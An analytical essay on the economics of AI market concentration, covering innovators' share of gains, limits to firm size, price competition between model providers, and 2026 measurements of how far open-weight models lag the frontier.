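A monopolist can't charge more for AI than customers would have to pay for a person who does the job equally well or an older model that is good enough. This limit doesn't apply to work that only the leading company's model can do. The company might therefore earn little on routine work, where many models compete, and a great deal on the most advanced work. *State of AI* finds that many customers pay extra for quality or reliability, and concludes that language models are not yet a commodity.

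Anyone who cites cheap food as a reason not to fear AI dominance is therefore assuming that AI, like food, will have many competing sellers.

### How much of the gain do innovators keep?

Competition has passed most of the gains from new technology on to customers. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators after the Second World War kept only about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). They captured 7 percent in the first year, and their share then fell by 20 percent a year as patents expired and competitors imitated or improved on their products.

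A simple formula comes close to his result. If an innovation brings the same benefit every year for ever, the innovator keeps

a × r / (r + δ)

where a is the fraction it captures at first, δ is the yearly rate at which its hold fades and r is the rate at which future benefits are discounted. With a at 7 percent, δ at 20 percent and r at 9 percent, this gives 2.2 percent.

Suppose an AI provider captures half the value of an advance at first, but competitors catch up so fast that its share halves every four months. It ends up with 2.1 percent of the total value, about the same as Nordhaus's average innovator. If its share falls by only 10 percent a year, it keeps 24 percent. Nordhaus's figure could therefore fit AI well while competitors are only months behind, but it could be much too low if one provider pulled away.

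Nordhaus's average also covers very different industries. Better weather forecasts rest on public knowledge and earn forecasters little extra profit, while drug companies with strong patents can keep much of the value of their inventions. Nordhaus thought that computing and internet firms kept even less than average, because competitors could enter easily and information was cheap to copy. Investors had valued these firms as if they would keep about 90 percent of the gains, which would have justified a $6 trillion rise in their value between 1995 and 2000. At the historical rate, the gains were worth only $400 billion to the firms. An AI company can keep its model's parameters secret, but competitors can still learn from the model's outputs.

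Even a small share of an enormous gain could make a company very powerful. If AI created $60 trillion of value a year, Amodei's figure for the world's labour, the 2.2 percent that Nordhaus estimates innovators keep would be $1.3 trillion a year. That is less than half the revenue Amodei imagines for a single AI company. But Nordhaus studied innovators who mostly faced imitators, so we cannot tell from his estimate how much a company without imitators would keep.

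### What limits the size of a firm?

A company could also expand by running other businesses itself instead of selling AI to them. Firms have usually stopped growing at some point. Ronald Coase argued that a firm expands until organising one more activity internally costs more than buying it from someone else. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the local knowledge that good decisions depend on, which is one reason those internal costs rise.

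In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this limit, because it can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy and lets headquarters process far more data. In their example of a café chain, a manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she keeps the café if she falls out with the chain. But a headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them better.

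In their model, coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated return that she could earn without headquarters. If headquarters can keep track of only K of its N cafés, central ownership is sure to create more value when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If α is 0.2 and a headquarters can follow ten of 100 cafés, coordination would have to multiply returns by 12. If AI let the headquarters follow all 100, a factor of 1.2 would be enough.

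Retailing has already moved this way. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out samples, and from 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Computers were probably only part of the cause, and four firms holding 40 percent of one industry is far from one firm controlling every industry. Walmart grew by using computers, and the companies that made them did not enter the grocery business. If AI providers sell to everyone, large firms in many industries could grow larger without being AI companies.

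Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that favour smaller units. Some knowledge is hard to record, and AI can fail in rare situations for which it has little data. Distance can matter even if AI makes every decision. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, for example, so a rover there must act on its own. Competition law can block mergers, and people may want a human judge or doctor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these forces to affect a shrinking part of the economy, but say local decisions may work better in turbulent periods.

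Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, gives more weight to such periods. He argues that central planners can run standardised operations but struggle when technology is uncertain, because breakthroughs come from many independent experiments. The Soviet Union concentrated its electronics research in the planned city of Zelenograd and fell behind Silicon Valley, where competing firms tried different ideas. A giant AI company could also run many experiments, but if copies of one model chose them all, the copies might share the same blind spots.

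An AI provider might also gain an advantage from how well its AIs coordinate. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that fast-working AI agents would let an organisation grow much larger before coordination broke down. A commenter on the post adds that copies of one AI, or different AIs from one company, can probably coordinate better with each other than with a competitor's. Each new user of a provider's AI would then make it more useful to the other users, as with a telephone network.

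There is little evidence yet that copies work together so well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which groups of AI agents often did no better than a single agent, and sometimes did worse. They think this favours centralisation, since one strong agent may be enough. But it is also evidence against the idea that a company can grow simply by adding copies.

Even if copies of an AI model coordinated perfectly, they would not necessarily produce one giant firm. Coase argued that a firm's size depends on the cost of organising work internally compared with dealing with outsiders, and AI could lower both costs. If two companies used copies of the same model to negotiate and check their contracts, they would have less reason to merge. The model's provider could then sell to most of the world's companies without owning any of them.

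## Why might AI become a commodity, and what could prevent it?

A company with the best AI can charge a high price only while its customers lack a good substitute. But even if competitors matched every advance it made, prices might not fall all the way to the cost of computing.

### What a lead is worth

The standard model of price competition comes from the 19th-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In his model, two companies sell the same product, which costs each of them $1 to supply, and customers buy from whoever is cheaper. If both charge $3, either can take the whole market by charging $2.90. The other would rather charge $2.80 than have no customers, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $1, below which they would lose money. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

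AI came close to being a commodity in 2024. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) calculated that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's in only about 55 percent of comparisons, and noted that prices reportedly barely covered the cost of running the models. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had built models that beat it.

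The seller of a better model doesn't have to match its rival's price. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to a customer. The follower's model succeeds 80 percent of the time and costs $1 to run, and the follower sells it at cost. The customer can expect to gain 0.80 × $10 − $1 = $7. If the leader's model succeeds 95 percent of the time, the customer will pay at most the price p at which

0.95 × $10 − p = $7, so p = $2.50

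If the leader's model also costs $1 to run, $1.50 of this is profit, a margin of 60 percent. More generally,

highest price = follower's price + value of the task × difference in success rates

If the follower's success rate rises to 94 percent, the most the leader can charge falls to $1.10, even though its own model is as good as before. But on a task worth $1,000, the original difference of 15 percentage points would let the leader charge up to $151.

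Customers who can check the results may prefer to retry with the cheaper model. If they can spot failures for free, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a success from the follower's model costs $1/0.80 = $1.25 on average. The leader could then charge at most 0.95 × $1.25 = $1.19 per attempt. The leader therefore gains the most from its lead on valuable work where mistakes are hard to spot or expensive.

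Bertrand's model also assumes that either seller could serve the whole market, but data centres have limited capacity. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, add a congestion cost of κ/(1 − u) to each request, where u is the share of capacity in use and κ sets the size of the effect. The cost is 2κ at half capacity, 10κ at 90 percent and 100κ at 99 percent. A provider near capacity has little reason to undercut its rivals, because it could not serve the customers it won. So while computing power is scarce, even identical models can sell for more than they cost to run. Computing power was scarce in 2026. In May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that renting Nvidia's Blackwell chip cost twice as much as in February.

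### How followers catch up

A leading AI company has some control over what its staff publish and what its models reveal, but almost none over what its competitors give away.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that AI will become a commodity because pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, gives no lasting advantage. His main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a reasoning model that he considers at least as good as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek published its money-saving methods for any research team to read. The underlying model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step, and DeepSeek trained it with low-precision arithmetic, which needs less hardware. But the $6 million covered only the computing for the pre-training run. Kannegieter (2025),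 in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, cites analysts who think DeepSeek spent many hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware. DeepSeek showed that a follower could catch up on much less money than the leaders had, but it still needed far more than most companies could spend.

A leading AI company can keep its methods secret. AI laboratories shared their findings on model design quite freely until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Korinek and Vipra write that competition then ended this openness. But a company that keeps its own findings secret can't stop DeepSeek or a university from publishing theirs.

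Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave, as when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. New companies often have to pay a premium to hire people from the leaders, which makes entry more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A leader can slow the loss of knowledge by offering higher pay and more computing power, which researchers value because they want to work on frontier models.

Distillation requires access to the answers of the leader's model. The leader can forbid distillation in its contracts and close suspicious accounts, but a determined follower may open new ones. Keeping the best model off the market, as the company in Davidson's scenario might, would work better, but the leader would lose whatever customers would have paid for it.

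Open-weight models are harder to stop, because the companies that release them may have no interest in selling AI. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its main business. At first, those models were also not good enough to compete any other way. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The leading AI company could ask governments to restrict future releases, but otherwise it must offer something better than the free models.

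Cheaper hardware has usually helped followers too. According to figures Korinek and Vipra cite, the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year while spending on it grew 3.09-fold, so a unit of computing became about 25 percent cheaper each year. A follower who repeated a training run two years later would pay 43 percent less, even without better algorithms. In 2026, however, prices rose, with the rental price of Nvidia's older H100 chip up 63 percent in the month before Semafor's May report. Leaders can add to the shortage by reserving capacity years ahead. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* reports that leading laboratories and the largest cloud companies sign deals for tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, on terms unavailable to thousands of smaller firms.

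Rivals that catch up hurt the leader only if customers are willing to switch. A *switching cost* is the money, time or data a customer loses by changing provider. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper, found that business customers were using several AI providers at once, probably because earlier software purchases had made them wary of depending on one. But Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, suspect that the alliances between AI laboratories and cloud companies are charging low prices now to lock in business customers who will later find it too expensive to leave. Low prices may therefore mean that models have become interchangeable, or that sellers are discounting to win customers they expect to charge more later.

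### Six earlier industries

In July 2026, Narayanan and Kapur argued in *Up the Stack* that competition would probably push the price of inference towards marginal cost. They based this partly on the history of six industries that needed enormous investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, commercial aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing.

In the first four, the companies that built the infrastructure mostly earned thin profits, while the businesses that used it got most of the benefit. Capital invested in American railways returned an estimated 15 percent a year up to 1860, counting indirect benefits, but then capacity caught up with demand and many railways went bankrupt. In the late 1990s, telecommunications capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their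 revenue as profit, which is often less than their investors could have earned elsewhere.

Cloud computing and chip manufacturing have avoided becoming commodities. Cloud companies rent out fairly standard computers, but they also run services that customers build their own software around, charge fees for moving data out, and sign customers to long-term spending commitments. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is protected by its near-monopoly on manufacturing the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a business with high capital costs can keep good margins only if it acquires the advantages of software or its market becomes concentrated. They expect AI laboratories to seek the advantages of software by selling applications that are hard to leave.

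Six industries are too few to estimate odds from, and their profits were thin for different reasons. Local electricity grids are usually monopolies whose prices regulators limit, so electricity is better evidence that governments would stop one company from dominating than that competitors would. Chip manufacturing may be the closest parallel to frontier AI, since the product keeps improving and customers pay extra for the latest generation. Of the six industries, it also came closest to having only one company at the frontier.

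### Why the market could concentrate

Training a model costs the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose training costs $10 billion, each task costs $1 to run, and customers want 10 billion tasks. A single provider would have an average cost of $2 per task. If four providers each trained their own model and split the tasks equally, the average would be $5. Economists call this a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so a provider can spread its training cost over many industries.

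The cost of a leading model has grown quickly. One estimate puts the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. By mid-2026 a leading model cost billions, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). *Compute Crunch* counts only five companies able to spend that much and judges that three of them had spent it without success. Money is therefore necessary but not enough, which protects the leaders even from rich newcomers.

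High training costs also make Bertrand competition unstable. If the price falls to $1 per task in the example above, no provider recovers its $10 billion training cost. Some will stop training new models or leave the market, and the survivors can then raise their prices. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms went through this in the 2000s, when many companies entered, lost money for years and then gave way to one or a few winners. A price war in AI could end the same way, so low prices now don't mean there will be many sellers later.

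A rough formula for the number of providers that a market can support is

n = m × S / F

where S is what customers spend on AI in a year, m is the margin left after the cost of running the models, and F is what each provider spends on training. With S at $100 billion, m at 50 percent and F at $10 billion, five providers can cover their training costs. If training spending then grows 3.09-fold in a year, as in the trend that Korinek and Vipra cite, and customers spend twice as much, there is room for only three. If customers spend ten times as much, there is room for 16. They leave open whether the cost of staying at the frontier or the expected profit will grow faster. A follower who distils or builds on open weights needs a much smaller F, so the formula applies mainly to companies that pay for their own discoveries.

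Four forces helped digital platforms *tip*, meaning that a small advantage grew until one company had most of the market. These were economies of scale, network effects, feedback from user data, and customers' reluctance to switch. AI has economies of scale. Reluctance to switch also seems to matter, since OpenAI still had far more users than its competitors in late 2024, when its models were only slightly better. Network effects are weaker, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins.

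The evidence is mixed on whether user data helps a leading AI company stay ahead. A provider with more users collects more examples of its model's mistakes, but Korinek and Vipra say such data are not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data feedback can favour a company that is behind if each extra batch of data helps much less than the last. *Contested Ground* finds that the powerful data feedback loops of search engines and social media seem to be largely absent from generative AI.

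### When would user data produce a monopoly?

Zhang and Zhang try to find the point at which this feedback becomes strong enough to eliminate competition. In their model, a company's stock of useful data D changes over time according to

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Here Q is how much customers use the company's AI, η is how much useful training data each unit of use produces, and μ is the rate at which old data become obsolete. If use stays constant, the stock of useful data settles at ηQ/μ. More data improve the model, and a better model attracts more customers, who supply more data.

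The simulation starts with four companies, one of which has 10 percent more data than the others. When η/μ is below about 1.5, the advantage fades and each company ends up with a quarter of the market. Above that, the advantage grows until one company has the whole market, even without mergers or unfair tactics.

Nobody has measured η/μ for the real AI industry. The authors set it to 1.2 in their standard case to start below the threshold. They suspect the industry is moving above it as companies train more on user feedback and synthetic data. The model assumes that user data stay with the company that collected them, that data matter more than computing power in training, and that returns to scale are increasing. Distillation weakens the first assumption, because a follower can learn from the leader's answers without having the leader's users. If user data are a minor source of improvement,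 as Korinek and Vipra believe, the industry may be unable to reach the threshold.

The mathematics behind the threshold is also shaky. Zhang and Zhang give a formula for when competition becomes unstable, but once the data stock has settled, η/μ cancels out of it. With their standard values, the force pulling companies apart is

2.5 × (1 − 1/4) × 1.3 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.58

and the force that is supposed to keep them level is only 0.6. By this formula, monopoly should follow even in the standard case, where the simulation finds stable competition. The 0.6 also measures how severely the market punishes companies that fall behind, which ought to drive companies apart. The model is useful for showing how a small advantage could grow, but the figure of 1.5 can't tell a regulator when to act.

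### Amodei's case for a few profitable companies

Amodei expects neither a monopoly nor a collapse in profits. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a hypothetical example of a model that cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But the company is spending $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year. Amodei expects the company to become profitable once training budgets stop growing so fast, as they eventually must, because computing power can't triple every year in an economy that grows by 10 or 20 percent.

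He thinks that margins will survive because AI will have three or perhaps four large providers, like cloud computing. A newcomer would need something like $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and its arrival would lower the profits it had come for. Amodei referred to the *Cournot equilibrium*, named after another 19th-century French mathematician, Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Cournot's model, companies decide how much to supply and the market then sets the price. If n equal companies sell the same product, and a 1 percent price cut raises total demand by ε percent, the margin is

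(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / (n × ε)

With an ε of 1.1, close to the short-run estimate by Demirer and colleagues, three companies selling identical models would have margins of 30 percent, four would have 23 percent and ten would have 9 percent. None of these margins would be enough to break even under Amodei's assumptions. He supposes that a provider spends about half its computing budget on training, so it must keep over 50 percent of its revenue after running costs.

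The difference would have to come from models not being identical. Amodei says that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even at different types of coding, and that AI models differ more than cloud services do. Margins in 2026 may support his view. Qiu's *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent by the middle of the year. A 70 percent margin means charging more than three times the running cost, far from Bertrand's result. But this is an outside estimate from a year when computing power was scarce, so it doesn't show how much of the margin would remain if supply caught up.

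Patel objected that a provider earns these margins only because it has a frontier model. If it stopped training new ones, it might be profitable for two months and then lose its advantage. In Zhang and Zhang's simulation, a company that stops doing research falls from 25 percent of the market to almost nothing within three years. If training is a permanent cost of staying in business, calling each model profitable on its own is misleading. Patel also noted that AI research spreads unusually fast. If progress slowed and every provider's success rate approached 100 percent, the differences between providers that Amodei's argument relies on would shrink, at least for tasks that AI can already do.

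Amodei raised a further objection to his own view. If AI models learn to build AI models, the ability to make them could spread throughout the economy. He called this "commoditizing the whole economy at once", because nobody would have a lasting advantage in anything. Davidson starts from the same ability but arrives at a single dominant company. The two scenarios differ in who can use such an AI. If one company keeps it to itself, that company may pull away, but if everyone can buy or copy it, new competitors become cheap to create.

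### A commodity with few sellers

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) separates two questions that people often merge, whether AI models will be interchangeable and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, illustrates the difference with oil, which is a commodity even though few companies can afford to drill for it in deep water. Gahntz combines the answers to the two questions into four scenarios.

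| | Building a model needs little capital | Building a model needs a lot of capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | *Generic AI*: many companies catch up, as with medicines whose patents have expired | *Brent Crude AI*: models are much the same, but only very large companies can produce them |
| **Models differ** | *Specialized Frontiers*: different companies lead in different fields, thanks to their own data and industry knowledge | *Big AI*: each generation needs more computing power, data and money, and a few giants stay ahead |

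In the Generic AI scenario, profits move to applications and to whoever reaches the customers. In Brent Crude AI, they go mainly to the owners of infrastructure, though software companies can still do well by building on cheap models. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify investors' very high valuations of frontier labs. Chipmakers and suppliers of computing power benefit in all four scenarios.

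Brent Crude AI shows why commodification alone is a weak safeguard. A market with four equal sellers of identical models has an HHI of 2,500, well above the level that US agencies call highly concentrated. If each seller has spare capacity, they could still compete prices down, as in Bertrand's model. If capacity is tight, Cournot's model fits better and the sellers keep a margin. Either way, a few companies would decide how much AI the world gets, and a merger or bankruptcy could have a large effect.

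However, none of the four scenarios ends with a single company, and even Big AI is an oligopoly. To dominate, one provider would also have to gain a large lead over the other large providers. High capital costs would then help it keep new competitors out.

### Buyers who always need the best model

The economics blogger Noah Smith has moved away from the commodity view. In December 2025 he wondered whether AI would become an important business with low margins, like airlines or solar power. The economist Jason Furman had similarly described the leading edge of AI as fiercely competitive. By April 2026, when Smith wrote *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* on his blog Noahpinion, AI agents that write software were bringing in a lot of revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be well ahead, and Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up.

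Smith's new argument concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic had delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. For most work, customers can stop paying for better models once one is good enough. But a bank defending itself against hackers needs a better model whenever the hackers get one, and the hackers have to keep up with the bank too. He expects the same in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising.

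The pricing formula shows how much this could be worth. Suppose a successful attack would cost a bank $10 million, and the leader's model stops 99.5 percent of attacks while the follower's stops 99 percent. For each serious attack, the better model is worth

$10,000,000 × 0.005 = $50,000

more than the follower's. In ordinary office work, a difference of half a percentage point would be worth almost nothing. The bank also can't simply retry, since it may learn that its defence failed only after the money is gone.

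But the bank can need a frontier model without depending on one company. Smith describes two leaders, and if their models are equally good at defence, the bank can use each company's offer to negotiate a lower price from the other. A provider can charge the full premium only while its model is better than everyone else's. Smith accepts that if progress slows, Google and the Chinese developers may catch up and drive margins down.

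## How far ahead are the leading AI companies?

The closer a provider's followers are, the less time it can charge Smith's bank the full premium. Some followers release open-weight models, and others sell closed models, which customers can use but not download. The nearest closed-model follower determines whether the provider has a monopoly on the most advanced work. Most published measurements of the gap cover open-weight models, which are further behind.

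### The lead over open-weight models

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is to find when a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the research firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 60.

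This lag differs somewhat from the lead, which is the time Z.ai will need to get from 51 to 60. Nobody can measure the lead until Z.ai gets there. The lag is shortest when an open-weight model has just come out, and it grows by a day every day until a better one appears.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones each day and takes the average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its Capabilities Index and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. Four months is at the low end of what Epoch's data support. The test counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. If its best-estimate score has to be higher than the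 closed model's, the lag is six months. The average capability gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Percentages can make the gap look smaller than it is. According to Business Today, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and put Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Epoch's 8-point gap is also only about 5 percent of a frontier model's score, but it represents more than half a year of progress.

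Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, uses METR's data on the length of task that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to closed models and another to open-weight models, and found a lag of 4.4 months. The closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so by the lead-to-gap formula they could do tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long

The open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, they would make up the difference of 0.8 doublings in

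0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) = 10.7 months

or by about the summer of 2027. This forecast is fragile, though. If open-weight models doubled every five months instead, catching up would take 44 months.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla's 4.4-month figure also applies to models running in large data centres. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than most companies can provide. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, so a company that wants to run AI on its own modest equipment is further behind than Mozilla's figure suggests.

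Governments have tested cybersecurity in more detail. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it ran few simulations, and because a model with the hacking skills can still get stuck if it loses track of a long plan.

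AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two organisations used different tests, so we can't tell whether the lag grew.

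A model can also be closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in overall capability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likens GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, as AISI did. In overall capability, it likens GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The most recent estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These lags are close to what others found earlier in the year, which is surprising because open-weight models had fallen a long way down the best-known index by December.

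### What changed in autumn 2026

| Date in 2026 | Closed model | Open-weight model | Difference in Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | 6 |
| June | Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 |
| July | Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| September, new set of tests | Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| November, index rebuilt | Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

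The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests twice in between, so a point in November is not equivalent to a point in July.

Part of the September jump came from Anthropic, which had replaced Fable 5 with a newer version. The new tests also seem to have been harder on open-weight models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each lost 12 or 13 points, while Anthropic's leading model lost seven. The gap between the two open-weight models narrowed from six points to five, with GLM-5.2 scoring 39 on the new tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. Then, around the start of November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that AI companies could not train on most of it, the financial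 news site PYMNTS reported.

Companies can train their models on the questions in a public test, or on very similar ones. Many AI laboratories do something milder, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. Their scores are genuine, but overstate how well the model does on other work. A private test, whose questions the tester keeps secret, makes this much harder. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. GLM-5.2, which came out after his analysis, was seven months behind on one private test and a year behind on another.

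Private tests also have weaknesses. A tester can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but to test a closed model it usually has to send the questions to the provider's servers and trust the provider not to keep them. Outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair or resemble real work. A rebuilt index may also measure different skills, in addition to having secret questions. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models lost some ground on an added measure of how often a model makes up facts. Making up facts is a real weakness, but it matters less to a programmer who can run the code and see whether it works.

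Open-weight models also don't always do worse on unfamiliar tests. In June, GLM-5.2 beat the two-month-old GPT-5.5 on a new test of office work that GLM-5.2 could not have trained for. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. Interconnects notes that an average can hide a very large difference on a single test, and predicts that open-weight models will stay closest in coding, where public data is plentiful and computers can check the answers. If customers mainly want coding, training for coding tests also makes the model more useful to them.

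The difference of 18 points and Raschka's lag of 93 days can both be right. If closed models improved a lot during the autumn, an open-weight model could be far below the frontier in November and still match the frontier of three months earlier. In *On Kimi K3*, written in July, thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six. He added that this was fewer months than before, but that more progress now happens in each month.

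Chinese laboratories may also be slowing down. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. American companies have also made distillation harder by improving their defences and hiding how their models reason. Tom's Hardware conjectures that the lag could grow to nine months. In support, it cites Epoch's figure of six to seven months as the gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Barry measured only cyber skills. The new chip rules are too recent to have held back Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released by early November, but their effect should show in the models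 of 2027.

If Chinese developers did fall behind, the leaders would still face competition from American open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo suggests that the leaders are about six months ahead of these models, twice their lead over Moonshot.

### The lead over the nearest closed rival

A company six months ahead of every open-weight model doesn't have a monopoly if a competitor is only one month behind it. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 60 points, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both had 57. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 87 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, and Fable 5.1 scored 85 percent. In late November, Fable 5.2 led the rebuilt Intelligence Index with 65 points. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between that and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47.

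Which model ranks first depends on the test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first on AISI's simulated network attack, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 held first place on its index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models then led in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

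But a company keeps its lead when one of its own models overtakes another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was in front for at least 194 days in a row. GPT-5 lost first place in October 2025 to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, by half a point. Epoch also counts a change of leader whenever a model gets a higher score, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Some leads would last longer if it ignored such differences, but differences that small are little evidence of dominance.

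First place has also moved between companies. In Epoch's data, Google took it in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. In June, Fable 5 scored higher than any of the models that had led in those months. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro was 1.1 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about one month of progress at Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year. The uncertainty in each score was several times larger than that gap.

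The best public models from different companies have been much closer to each other than to the best open-weight models. Since GPT-4, no company has led in public models for long enough to count as a monopolist at the frontier.

### Unreleased models

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the real lag. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

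The effect on the lead depends on how long each company waits before it releases a model:

real lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the leader's public model is four months ahead of the best open-weight model, and the leader keeps each new model to itself for three months. If the open-weight developer releases its models immediately, the real lead is seven months. If two closed rivals both wait three months, the public lead between them equals the real one. A company that waits six months could appear to be a month behind a rival that releases immediately, when it is really five months ahead.

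Axios described two companies, so its report is good evidence that the lead over open-weight models is longer than it looks, but much weaker evidence that either company is far ahead of the other. The hidden part of a lead could still matter a great deal, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own AI research.

### From months of lead to control of production

In Davidson's scenario, a company that starts with $1 trillion of self-reproducing capital needs 8.6 doublings to match the world's $400 trillion. To finish before a follower catches up, its capital would have to double every

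lead / 8.6

even if everyone else's stood still.

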